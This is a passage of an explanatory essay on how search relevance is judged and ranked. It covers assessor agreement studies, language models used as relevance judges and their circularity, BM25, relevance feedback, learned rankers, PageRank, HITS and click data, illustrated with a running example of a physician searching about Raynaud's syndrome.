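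Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, ran a much larger test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organises TREC. She used 48 stated needs from the conference's fourth round. In each case, the assessor who had written the need had already judged the pool. Two other assessors now independently rejudged up to 200 documents that the first had called relevant and up to 200 that the first had not. Voorhees measured how far they agreed by the overlap of their choices. If A and B are the sets of documents that two assessors call relevant,

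overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

*Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), a report on a similar evaluation with student assessors, gives Voorhees's overlaps as 0.301 to 0.494. The lowest figure is for all three assessors together, since a third assessor can only shrink the set that everyone accepts. Voorhees also treated one assessor's choices as a search system's results and scored them against another's. Precision was between 0.605 and 0.819, and recall between 0.528 and 0.695. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) reports that she inferred from such figures a practical upper limit for search systems of about 65% precision at 65% recall. She reasoned that a system can hardly agree with people more than they agree with one another.

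She then ranked 33 retrieval systems with different sets of judgements. Any of the three assessors could supply the judgements for each need, so there were 3^48 possible combinations, roughly 8 × 10^22, and she sampled from them. She also tried the documents that any assessor had accepted and those that every assessor had accepted. To compare two rankings she used Kendall's tau,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

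where C is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed ones a tau of −1. The mean tau was 0.938, according to NIST's *Consistency*, a summary of the results. Thirty-three systems form 528 pairs, so on average only about 16 pairs changed places.

A second experiment used 50 needs from the sixth round and 74 systems. Assessors at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents. Their judgments had a 33% overlap with those of the original assessors, and the ranking of the systems again changed little.

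Assessors who disagree about which documents are relevant can still agree about which system is better. Suppose two assessors each accept ten documents on the treatment of Raynaud's syndrome, and only six are the same, so they agree on six of the 14 documents that either accepts, an overlap of 0.43. System X returns ten documents, including five of the shared six, two that only the first assessor accepts and one that only the second accepts. System Y also returns ten, including three of the shared six and one that only the first assessor accepts. The first assessor's judgments give X a precision of 0.7 and Y 0.4. The second's give X 0.6 and Y 0.3, so X scores higher than Y with either assessor.

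Averaging over many needs makes such agreement more likely. As a rough model, write the score of system i on need t, with assessor a, as

score = q(i) + b(t, a) + e(i, t, a).

Here q is the system's general quality, b is the part that depends on the need and on the assessor's generosity, and e is whatever remains. When the engineer subtracts one system's score from another's on the same need, b cancels because it is the same for both. If the remaining differences are independent from one need to the next, with standard deviation σ, their average over n needs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ = 0.2 and 48 needs, this is about 0.03. A real difference of 0.1 between two systems is then easy to detect, although it would be too small to distinguish from random variation on a single need.

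In this model, the result should fail when an assessor's tastes favour one kind of system on every need, because averaging preserves the bias. Suppose Y had instead returned three of the shared documents and all four that only the second assessor accepts. That assessor would give Y 0.7 and rank it ahead of X. If the same happened on every need, Y would have the higher average.

Exceptions also occur in practice. Saracevic reviewed the experiments and found that system rankings on individual queries differ a good deal even where the averages agree. In a 2001 experiment, Voorhees herself found that the systems best at retrieving highly relevant pages were not the best at retrieving relevant pages in general. Three assessors agreed only 34% of the time on which page was best. The physician has one query and may have time for only one document, so a robust average is of limited use to her.

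So Taube was right that absolute scores mean little by themselves. Voorhees agrees, and says that engineers shouldn't compare scores from different collections. Despite disagreement about what is relevant, a test collection can measure which of two systems does better on average for information needs like those in the collection.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) tested whether Voorhees's result still holds for modern systems. They used a 2019 TREC collection with short passages, four grades of relevance and no written account of what each searcher wanted. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged it, two for each query. The overlap was only 0.15, but the tau between rankings was 0.897. The paper gives a tau of 0.890 for Voorhees's work, while NIST's summary gives 0.938, perhaps because the two figures come from different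 comparisons. By either figure, Voorhees's result held despite much greater disagreement.

They also scored the new assessors as if they were search systems. People could reach about 0.81 out of a possible 1 on nDCG@10, which is higher when a system puts the highest-graded documents near the top of its first ten results. Two systems built on language models, RankZephyr and RankGPT, had reached 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would probably have learned the original assessors' habits rather than become more useful. Some systems ranked considerably lower under the new judgements, especially proprietary language models and systems trained to imitate them.

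### Subject knowledge and the user's opinion

The experiments so far measure whether people agree, but people can agree and still be wrong. The Danish information scientist Birger Hjørland objected to treating the user's opinion as the standard of relevance. In 2002, he and Frank Sejer Christensen defined a thing as relevant to a task if it makes achieving the task's goal more likely. On this definition, relevance is a fact about the world that the user may be mistaken about.

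In their example, someone who believes that bad communication between mother and child causes schizophrenia will find studies of family interaction relevant, while someone who believes the cause is genetic will look for studies of genes. If the cause is genetic, the first person may be completely satisfied with documents that do nothing for patients. On this view, a good judge of relevance must know the subject and sometimes take a side in a scientific dispute.

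The physician might likewise reject the safety report if she saw it on the first day. If the migraine pill is the cause, the report was relevant by Hjørland's definition even before she realized it.

A defender of users' judgements can reply that nobody can settle the dispute before the search. The searcher may be reading to find out which theory of schizophrenia is right, and a system that had already chosen one would hide the evidence for the other. She also has to understand and trust a document before it can help her. If her opinion doesn't count, an expert's has to replace it, and experts disagree too. The medical researchers in Rees and Schultz's experiment agreed only 58% of the time.

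A 1985 test supports both sides to some extent. David Blair and M. E. Maron studied a system that held 40,000 documents for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers made 51 requests, and trained searchers repeated each search until the lawyers were satisfied that they had enough. Blair and Maron then gave the lawyers samples of unretrieved documents to judge and estimated that the system had found only 20% of the relevant ones. The lawyers' satisfaction was a poor guide to what they were missing, as Hjørland would expect, but Blair and Maron discovered this by relying on the lawyers' own judgements of the samples.

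Treating relevance judgements as evidence of utility narrows the disagreement. Hjørland's definition is close to utility because it concerns what actually helps. A user's judgement is usually good evidence of what helps, since she knows her situation best, but it is weaker evidence when the outcome depends on facts she doesn't know.

### Language models as judges

A language model acting as a judge receives a query or a stated need, a document and instructions, and returns a grade. It can grade far more documents than a team of assessors can read. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) describes an early trial in which GPT-3.5 judged question-and-passage pairs from a 2021 TREC collection. Its agreement with the official assessors on whether a passage was relevant was not much better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.26). The best retrieval system under the human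 judgements still came first under the model's, but the model's judgements were less sensitive to differences between systems.

In 2024, Paul Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft reported better results from Bing. They collected careful feedback from real searchers about which search results had been useful, then refined a language model's instructions until its labels agreed with that feedback. The model then matched searchers' preferences better than paid workers did, at a fraction of the cost. This is a fair comparison because human assessors, like the model, usually judge relevance on behalf of someone else. However, paraphrasing the instructions could change the model's accuracy.

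*LLMJudge* (2024) reports on a shared task of the same name, which drew 39 model-based judges from seven groups. The organisers compared these judges with people on passages from a 2023 TREC collection. The judges' agreement with people varied considerably on single documents, but much less on the ranking of systems. *Judging the Judges* (2025), which analyses the resulting collection of judgements, reports agreement on rankings generally above 0.85. Some judges gave much higher or lower grades than others, so a researcher who combines their judgements has to put them on a common scale first.

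More recent results are similar. Keller and colleagues' models also agreed only moderately with people about single documents. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), judgements from the system Jev reproduced human rankings on two collections with a tau between 0.90 and 0.93. The paper cites Voorhees's figure of 0.9 as the point from which rankings are functionally equivalent. Across all the study's collections, at least 94.5% of Jev's grades were the same as the human grade or one level away. This margin is generous, because one level can separate a useful document from one that only mentions the subject.

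Like human assessors, models thus show moderate agreement about documents and strong agreement about systems. A high tau is weak evidence that their individual judgements are good, or that they judge relevance as people do, because averaging reduces the effect of any judge's errors if those errors don't favour particular systems.

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes an experiment, prompted by Voorhees's result, on how far judgements could move towards randomness without upsetting the ranking of systems. Its author had documents drawn at random from the pools and counted them as relevant. The resulting rankings still correlate positively with the official ones, which shows that part of the agreement does not depend on judging relevance. But the correlation is far below a tau of 0.9, and the rankings misplace the best systems. A likely explanation is that documents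 which many systems retrieve are more often relevant, so a system gains by resembling the others. The best systems also find good documents that the others miss, and random judgements give them little credit for it.

In 2025, Naghmeh Farzi and Laura Dietz tried to make models' judgements easier to inspect by having models grade a passage separately for exactness, coverage, topicality and fit with the context, and then combining the grades. They reported that this brought the rankings of systems closer to those based on human judgements. The separate grades also show which criterion a passage failed. The list of criteria is narrower than the ones Schamber and Barry obtained from people, though. It leaves out whether the reader already knows the material or trusts its source, which a model can't grade without information about the reader.

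### When the same model ranks and judges

Judging and ranking are nearly the same task. A *re-ranker* is a model that reorders the first results of a search by estimating how relevant each one is. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) uses such models as judges and compares them with TREC assessors on collections from five successive years. If the same model can do both tasks, however, an engineer may end up using it to judge its own rankings.

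Suppose a model gives every document d a grade J(d), and a search system sorts its results by J(d). If the engineer evaluates that order with the same grades, no other order of those documents can score higher, so the system is certain to get a perfect score whatever J leaves out. If the model gives the safety report the lowest grade because it never mentions Raynaud's syndrome, the system will put the report last and get a perfect score, and a better system that put it first would score lower.

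Partial circularity also biases judgements. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that model judges clearly favour search systems that use language models. Human judges placed "oracle" rankers, which work from the human judgements themselves, above the language-model rankers, but model judges reversed the order. Averaging across information needs can't remove this bias, because it favours the same systems each time.

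A model judge may prefer another model's ranking without being biased, because that ranking might really be better than the one based on human labels, which contain errors. Parry and colleagues' finding that the leading systems come close to human performance makes this possible. The model's own grades can't show whether its preference is right, so somebody has to go back to searchers and see which documents helped them.

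In 2025, Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz used the circularity to argue that models can't replace human assessors. They were responding to a claim that UMBRELA, a judging method based on a language model, could fully replace them in TREC evaluations. They submitted a system designed to exploit automatic scoring, and it got inflated scores without retrieving better documents. They also simulated every competitor using UMBRELA as the last stage of its ranking, and found that this distorted the order of the systems. Their argument is mainly that a model judge may agree well with people about existing systems but stop doing so once engineers start building systems to score well with it.

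An engineer can still use a model judge to discard obviously poor versions of a program, provided that the program doesn't contain the same model or a closely related one and that people regularly judge a sample. Clarke and Dietz's argument is strongest against making the model's grades the final standard.

### Whose standard a model applies

Model judges have stable leanings that differ from people's, but these leanings aren't rival views about what a search is for. When they saw only the query, for example, Keller and colleagues' models accepted far more documents than people did. Such a model can be said to have its own standard only in the sense that a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has one. The scale is consistent, but its reading is wrong because it doesn't match the person's weight. Likewise, a model that judges a document relevant is wrong if the document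 wouldn't serve the searcher.

Researchers who build language models to judge relevance train them on text that people wrote, adjust their instructions in response to searchers' feedback and measure success by agreement with human judgements. When a model's judgement differs from the searcher's considered judgement, researchers normally change the model.

A model can do more than copy verdicts. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers use programs that learn from a reviewer's decisions about some documents to choose which others to retrieve. Cormack and Grossman note that published results for such programs considerably exceed 65% precision and recall, the limit that Voorhees had inferred from how often people agree. One reason may be that a program with feedback from one reviewer can learn her standard, which a second reviewer doesn't share, and then predict her decisions about documents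 she has never seen.

A model might even judge relevance better than the searcher. If its training texts report that some migraine pills cause cold fingers, and its input lists the patient's medications, it could give the safety report a high grade that the physician would at first reject. On Hjørland's definition, the model's grade would be the correct one. But it would be correct because the report helps to warm the patient's fingers, which is the patient's and the physician's goal. The model can have more information than they do about how to reach that goal without having any interest in whether they reach it.

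A paid assessor who has never had cold fingers also judges relevance for somebody else. Dreyfus and Haugeland could answer that the assessor has been ill, has worried about other people and draws on that experience. Janes's agreement figures can't separate the effect of such experience from that of ordinary knowledge. Language models are better evidence, since they often match or beat paid assessors with no apparent concerns of their own. That counts against the view that a judge must care about something to recognise what is relevant to another person. Dreyfus and Haugeland can still reply that the models' competence derives from people with concerns, who produced the texts, feedback and judgements that shaped the models.

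## How a ranking function scores documents

When the physician starts her search, nobody has yet judged any document for her. The system has her three words, the text of the documents and whatever its engineers learned from earlier searches. A *ranking function* is a formula or model that uses these to score each document, and the system sorts the documents by score.

### The probability ranking principle

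The usual justification for such a list is the *probability ranking principle*. It holds that a system serves its user as well as its data allow if it ranks documents by the probability that this user would find them relevant. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that this is true under certain assumptions. He credited the principle to William Cooper, who had proposed the logical definition of relevance and also questioned the principle.

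In *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) leave the judgement of relevance to the user and suggest that a relevant document is one she would like the system to point her to, whether or not it is on her topic. The safety report on migraine pills could therefore have a very high probability of relevance, but that probability is difficult to estimate.

A small calculation shows why the order is the right one. The textbook section *The PRP with retrieval costs* (2008) assigns a cost C₀ to showing a non-relevant document and a cost C₁ to leaving out a relevant one. If p is the probability that a document is relevant, the system should next show the document with the lowest value of

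C₀ × (1 − p) − C₁ × p = C₀ − (C₀ + C₁) × p.

The right-hand side falls as p rises, so the next document is always the one with the highest p, whatever the two costs are. The costs affect only where the list should stop. Suppose a useless abstract costs the physician one minute and a missed relevant one costs her four. Three documents with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then have values of −2, −0.5 and +0.5. The system should show the first two in that order and leave out the third, because showing it would cost more on average than omitting it. If a missed relevant document cost her 19 minutes, the third would have a value of −1 and the system should show it too, still in last place.

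The calculation assumes that a document's usefulness doesn't depend on which others the user sees, and that every document is either relevant or not, so all relevant documents are worth the same. The probabilities must also be correct, but *The 1/0 loss case* notes that they never are in practice. Van Rijsbergen's chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* states that the principle can be shown to hold only for one query at a time, not for average performance over many.

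Ranking is harder when documents can be relevant to different degrees. Suppose one document is certain to help the physician a little, and another has a 30% chance of solving her problem. The first ranks higher by probability of helping, and the second by how much it might help. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, concluded that neither order is adequate alone and that no single principle can replace both. The only general solution they saw was to explore the effect of every possible ranking on the user, and even ten documents can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways.

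### BM25

A system can't look up the probability that the physician will like a document, so it needs a substitute that it can compute. The best-known one is BM25 (the letters stand for "best match"), which grew out of research in the 1970s and 1980s. Robertson and Zaragoza derive it in a few steps. By Bayes' theorem, ranking by the probability of relevance gives the same order as ranking by

P(document | relevant) / P(document | not relevant),

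which is how much more likely this text would be among the relevant documents than among the others. They then assume that words occur independently of one another within each of the two groups. This turns the ratio into a product with one factor per word, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Finally, they assume that words outside the query are equally likely in both groups, so these words drop out.

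"Raynaud" and "syndrome" plainly don't occur independently. Robertson and Zaragoza defend the assumption partly on the ground that similar models work remarkably well in other fields despite the same fault. The resulting score is a sum over the query words that occur in the document:

score = Σ idf × tf / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl/avdl) + tf).

- *idf*, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. It is ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n the number that contain the word. The idea comes from Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*. She proposed measuring how specific a word is by how often people use it, not by what it means.
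- *tf*, the term frequency, is the number of times the word occurs in the document. With k₁ = 1 and a document of average length, the fraction is 0.5 for one occurrence, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten, and it never reaches 1. Repetition is evidence that the document is about the thing the word names, and after a few occurrences there is little left to prove.
- *dl/avdl* is the document's length divided by the average length. Some long documents are wordy, so their repetitions should count for less, while others cover more ground and deserve no penalty. The number b, between 0 and 1, sets a compromise.
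- *k₁* controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score. The theory doesn't supply values for k₁ or b, so engineers have to choose them, typically by testing several values on a collection with relevance judgements.

Suppose a collection has 100,000 summaries averaging 20 words. "Raynaud" occurs in 100 of them, "syndrome" in 5,000 and "treatment" in 25,000, so their idf values are 6.9, 2.9 and 1.1. Three of the summaries read as follows.

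- *Trial:* "Treatment of Raynaud syndrome with a new drug. The treatment warmed the fingers of Raynaud patients without lowering blood pressure."
- *Survey:* "Raynaud syndrome is more common in countries with cold winters."
- *Safety report:* "This migraine pill can narrow small arteries and leave the fingers painfully cold."

With k₁ = 1 and b = 0.5, their scores for "Raynaud syndrome treatment" are:

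| Document | From "Raynaud" | From "syndrome" | From "treatment" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Survey | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Safety report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trial deserves to rank first. But the survey scores nearly as well, although it is no use to the physician, and the safety report scores zero because it shares no words with her query, although it may be the most useful of the three.

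Because documents with none of the query's words score zero, a search system can skip them. It keeps an index that lists, for each word, the documents containing it, and it answers the physician's query by merging three of these lists. It finds likely candidates without checking the whole collection, as a solution to the frame problem must, but only by treating documents without her words as if they were irrelevant to her task.

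Simple differences in vocabulary cause the same failure. Cummins (2017) points out in *Relevance Feedback and Query Expansion* that an exact search for "plane fuel" misses documents that use "aircraft" or "jet". A list of synonyms would fix that, but it would not connect "Raynaud syndrome treatment" with a migraine pill, because that connection is a medical fact about what the pill does.

A BM25 score is also not a probability. The derivation drops quantities that are the same for every document, since they don't affect the order, and Robertson and Zaragoza note that they are hard to restore. The trial's score of 6.8 means that it is more likely to be relevant than the survey, but the physician can't tell from the score whether either is likely to help.

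### How marking results changes the query

Relevance feedback lets the user correct the ranking. Rocchio's formula, from the 1960s, represents each document and query as a *vector*, a list of numbers with one weight per word. When the user has marked some results as relevant and others as not relevant, the system computes

new query = α × old query + β × average relevant document − γ × average non-relevant document.

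The designers choose α, β and γ to set how much weight the marks carry relative to the original words. *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback* (Salton and Buckley, 1990) describes the effect as moving the query towards the relevant items and away from the others.

Suppose the physician's first results include a case report about a man whose fingers turned cold after he started a migraine pill. She marks it as relevant and the survey as not relevant. With α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, and leaving out "syndrome" for brevity, the update is:

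| Word | Old query | Case report | Survey | New query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raynaud | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.175 |
| treatment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| migraine | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| pill | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| fingers | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| countries | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 (from −0.15) |

The system scores a document by multiplying the document's weight for each word by the query's weight for that word and adding the products. If the safety report has a weight of 0.5 for each of "migraine", "pill", "fingers" and "cold", its score rises from 0 to 3 × 0.5 × 0.375, or about 0.56. The report now appears in the list, though she typed none of its words.

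To test whether feedback finds anything new, Salton and Buckley removed the documents the user had already seen, then compared the old and new searches. Otherwise the case report she had just read would move up the list and look like an improvement.

The physician made this update possible by recognising that the case report mattered. It also depended on luck. The case report happened to contain both "Raynaud" and "migraine", and if no early result had linked the two, she would have had nothing useful to mark. A system can also work without her marks by assuming that the first five or ten results are relevant. According to Robertson and Zaragoza, this *blind feedback* can improve results on average but tends to fail on difficult queries, where the first results may be poor.

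### Rankers that learn from judged examples

Many newer rankers compare meanings instead of counting shared words. A neural network turns the query and each document into an *embedding*, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers that don't stand for particular words. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors, so a document about "aircraft" can match a query about a "plane". The safety report can also get some credit, because cold fingers are a sign of Raynaud's syndrome.

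Engineers train such a network on queries paired with documents that people or models have judged for relevance. If the network scores an irrelevant document above a relevant one, the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers, called *parameters*, to move the query's vector closer to the relevant document and farther from the irrelevant one. This method is called *contrastive learning*. The course slides *Introduction to Information Retrieval* call Rocchio's method a precursor of it. Unlike Rocchio's formula, which changes one query during one search, training changes how the network represents every later query.

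Engineers often want to raise nDCG, the ranking measure that Parry and colleagues used to compare rankers with human assessors. Each document has a relevance grade g, and a document in position i contributes g/log₂(i + 1), so a good document counts for less the further down it is. The nDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest sum that any order could reach. Suppose an assessor gives the trial a 2, the survey a 0 and the safety report a 3. The order trial, survey, safety report gives 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5. The best order gives 3 + 1.26 + 0 = 4.26, so the nDCG is 0.82.

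If the assessor had given the safety report a 0, the same order would have scored a perfect 1. The objective therefore depends on the assessor's standard of relevance as well as the formula. nDCG changes only when documents swap places, so small changes to the parameters often leave it the same. Engineers therefore usually train on a smoother quantity that tends to rise with nDCG.

In 2026, language models commonly work as re-rankers, reading the query together with one or more documents at a time. On the 2019 TREC passages, BM25 alone reaches an nDCG of about 0.5 over the first ten results, while RankZephyr and RankGPT reach about 0.8. Part of their lead may reflect the original assessors' habits.

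A language model used as a re-ranker can only reorder the documents it receives. If BM25 supplies the list, the safety report never reaches the model, even if the model would have ranked it highly. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding candidates from an embedding model. But many documents mention cold fingers, and without the patient's list of medicines even a very good ranker has little basis for putting the safety report first.

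### When documents depend on one another

The probability ranking principle scores each document as if the user would see it alone. Robertson thought this was the principle's major problem. William Goffman had already assumed that one relevant document can raise or lower the value of the information in others.

Exact duplicates are the simplest case. Suppose the trial has a 0.6 chance of being relevant, the collection holds a second copy of it, and an unrelated review has a 0.3 chance. The principle puts the two copies first, because they give an expected 1.2 relevant documents, against 0.9 for the trial and the review. But the copies are either both relevant or both irrelevant, so the chance that the physician finds anything relevant is 0.6, against 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72 for the trial and the review. The principle still maximises the expected number of relevant documents, but she now cares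 about finding at least one.

Documents can also all be irrelevant to the same user without being copies of each other. Suppose 100 people type "Raynaud syndrome treatment", of whom 60 are physicians who want trials and 40 are patients who want leaflets. Every trial has a 0.6 probability of relevance and every leaflet 0.4, so ranking by probability fills the first page with ten trials and the patients find nothing they want. Nine trials and one leaflet would give everybody something. Robertson and Zaragoza set such cases aside because their theory concerns one user with one need, but an engine that receives only the query can't tell which of the 100 people it is serving.

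Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, built a ranker for people who need just one relevant result. Finding the best possible set of ten documents takes too much computation, so the ranker picks one document at a time. It starts with the document most likely to be relevant. For each later position, it assumes that all its earlier picks were irrelevant and chooses the document most likely to be relevant in that case. This works like Rocchio's formula with negative marks that no user has made. They also built a ranker that aims to make all ten results relevant, and it assumes that every earlier pick was relevant. The comparison used 249 TREC queries, and all three rankers in it used the same kind of probability model.

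| What the ranking aims for | Queries with at least one relevant result in the top ten | Queries with ten relevant results | Average precision of the top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As many relevant results as possible | 79.1% | 2.0% | 0.333 |
| At least one | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.269 |
| All ten | 67.1% | 8.4% | 0.337 |

The ranker designed to return one good result left fewer users with no relevant documents, but gave the average user fewer of them. It also handled disagreement between assessors better. On 50 queries that two assessors had judged separately, it returned something acceptable to an average of 1.62 of the two, compared with 1.28 for the standard ranking. Its results were also more varied, although nobody had programmed it to seek variety. For "Trojan horse", its first ten results covered five meanings of the phrase, compared with three for the standard ranking.

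Some documents are useful only together. Suppose a leaflet names the active ingredient of the patient's migraine pill, and a pharmacology paper reports that this ingredient narrows the arteries of the fingers, without mentioning the pill. Neither document alone gives the physician a reason to act, but together they may explain the whole case. Cooper's minimal premiss sets have the same structure.

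Chen and Karger's method doesn't help here, because it adds documents one at a time and neither document in the pair looks promising by itself. The computation needed to test combinations grows quickly, since 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. A language model that reads several documents at once might detect the connection, but only if an earlier stage, which scored the two separately, had selected both.

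### What in a ranker resembles a goal

BM25 scores a document by adding up weights. The sum would be the same if the physician had already found her answer elsewhere, so BM25 isn't pursuing a goal while it runs. The case for a goal is stronger with a learned ranker, because its training compares results with a target and corrects the parameters when the results fall short. If that is all it means to have a goal, the training process has one.

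However, the designers choose that target. Chen and Karger changed it twice, and the ranking changed accordingly each time. Engineers usually keep a ranker's parameters fixed once it is in use. If the physician's search fails, the ranker therefore stays the same unless someone records the failure and retrains it.

The physician's purpose enters the ranking function only as input, through her query, the results she marks and any facts she supplies about the patient. The losses in the decision calculation are also hers. When designers put a number on a missed document, they are estimating how bad missing it would be for her.

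Chen and Karger considered the complaint that a ranker built to raise a particular measure merely "teaches to the test". They replied that this happens when the measure fails to capture what people want from the system. Their reply makes what people want the standard of success. Robertson (2000), in *On theoretical argument in information retrieval*, likewise observes that in an ordinary search the user must always decide whether the retrieval was good.

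## How links and clicks carry other people's judgements into the ranking

People who judge a page to be good often leave a trace of that judgement. They link to it from their own pages, or they click on it in a list of results and don't return to the list. Web search engines collect these links and clicks from millions of people and use them to rank pages for later searchers.

### Why word matching failed on the early web

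Engineers had developed word-matching formulas on collections of articles, abstracts and reports written by people who weren't trying to influence a search system. On the web, anyone could publish anything. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, Kleinberg illustrated the resulting problem with the query "Harvard". By the late 1990s, over a million pages contained the word. The university's home page is a natural answer to the query, but it didn't use the word most often or most prominently, so a formula like BM25 wouldn't necessarily rank it first.

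A specific technical question may have only a few pages that answer it, but a broad topic has thousands of topically relevant pages, and the searcher needs the best handful. Kleinberg called this the abundance problem. Some of the best pages don't contain the query. Kleinberg saw no reason to expect the home pages of Honda or Toyota to include the phrase "automobile manufacturers".

Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page ran into the same problem when they were building Google as doctoral students at Stanford. Their paper *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual web search engine* (2012, a reprint of the 1998 original) describes a major search engine that answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a three-word insult and a picture. A page that short closely resembles the query. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines listed its own home page in the first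 ten results for its name.

The links on the web already contained the missing information. Somebody who writes about Harvard and links to the university's home page has picked that page from a million others. Kleinberg wrote that links contain "latent human judgment", because whoever adds a link has to some extent vouched for the page it leads to.

### PageRank on a four-page web

An engine could simply count the links to each page, but a link from a hospital's website is better evidence than one from a page nobody reads. Brin and Page's *PageRank* therefore weights each link by the rank of the page it comes from, and divides that rank among all the links on the page. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, then

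PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)),

where C(T) is the number of links on page T, N is the number of pages on the web, and d is usually 0.85. (Brin and Page printed the formula without the N, which makes the ranks add up to N instead of 1.) They explained it with an imaginary "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links at random. At each step the surfer follows a link with probability d, and otherwise gets bored and jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of visits it receives in the long run.

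The definition is circular, since each rank depends on other ranks. The engine gets round this by giving every page the same rank to begin with and applying the formula again and again until the numbers settle. Take a web of four pages. A patient's blog links to a treatment guideline and to a pharmacist's reading list. The reading list links to the guideline. The guideline links to the safety report on migraine pills, and the safety report links back to the guideline. In the first round the guideline gets

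0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.25/2 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.569.

| Page | Pages that link to it | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guideline | Blog, reading list, safety report | 0.250 | 0.569 | 0.388 | 0.542 | 0.471 |
| Safety report | Guideline | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.521 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| Reading list | Blog | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Blog | None | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

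The guideline and the safety report link to each other, so rank swings back and forth between them for a while. The safety report and the reading list each have one incoming link, but the safety report ends up with about eight times the reading list's rank because its link comes from the guideline.

The value of d affects the result, and engineers chose it by trial. In *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, Boldi, Santini and Vigna call the choice "eminently empirical" and note that most people still use the original 0.85.

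PageRank doesn't depend on the query, so Google combined it with a score for matching words. Google also treated the words of a link as a description of the page it points to. If the guideline's author links to the safety report with the words "medicines that can cause Raynaud syndrome", the report matches two of the physician's three words, although its own text contains neither and it scored zero under BM25. The guideline's author knew that certain medicines cause the condition, and the engine can use this connection without having worked it out.

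In *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, Brin and Page (1998) conceded that a page's importance is subjective and depends on the reader's interests, knowledge and attitudes. They claimed only to measure how much interest and attention people in general give it. That measure helps the physician if other people who write about cold fingers care about much the same things as she does.

### Hubs and authorities

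Kleinberg's method, HITS, starts from the query. It takes about 200 results from a word-matching engine, then adds the pages those results link to and, for each result, up to 50 pages that link to it. The set usually has 1,000 to 5,000 pages. A good page that doesn't contain the query can enter the set if one of the 200 results links to it, so the safety report would enter through the guideline's link.

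Counting links within this set works better than counting them across the whole web, but for the query "java" it still put advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon's bookshop near the top. Kleinberg noticed that pages about the programming language had something else in common: the same pages tended to link to several of them. He called a page that links to many good sources a *hub* and a page that many good hubs link to an *authority*. Each page p gets an authority weight x(p) and a hub weight y(p), and the method repeats two steps:

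- x(p) becomes the sum of y(q) over all pages q that link to p.
- y(p) becomes the sum of x(q) over all pages q that p links to.

After each round, the algorithm rescales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The bookshop has many incoming links, but they come from pages that don't link to other sources on Java, so its authority weight stays low.

Kleinberg thus got a set of pages on one subject without analysing their text any further. Andy Clark and Hubert Dreyfus have both drawn on link analysis in arguments about how machines find what is relevant. But Kleinberg's method suits broad topics better than the physician's case, because it finds what people who write about a subject commonly recommend, and few of them may have written about her patient's combination of problems.

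### What a click is evidence of

Only the minority of people who write web pages create links, but everybody who searches produces clicks, with no extra effort. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) investigated how far a search engine can treat clicks as relevance judgements. Students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the first phase, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more.

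The first result may usually have been better, or the students may have trusted Google's order. To find out, the researchers altered the results shown to some students in a second group of 22. In one condition they swapped the top two results, and in another they reversed the whole first page. None of the students suspected anything. Other people judged how promising each result's summary looked.

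The students evidently trusted the order. With the top two results swapped, the judges preferred the result in second place in 36 cases. In these, the students clicked only the first result ten times, only the second seven times, both twice and neither 17 times. But they didn't follow the order blindly. When the researchers reversed the page, the average position of a click moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and the number of clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Among clicks on the first five positions, the chosen results were also less relevant on average in the reversed condition than in the other two.

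So a click is better evidence that the searcher preferred one result to others she had seen than that the page is relevant. Joachims and colleagues turned this into a rule that a searcher prefers a clicked result to every result above it that she skipped. If the physician clicks the first, third and fifth results, the engine can infer that she preferred the third to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth. It can't infer whether she preferred the first or the third, because she clicked both.

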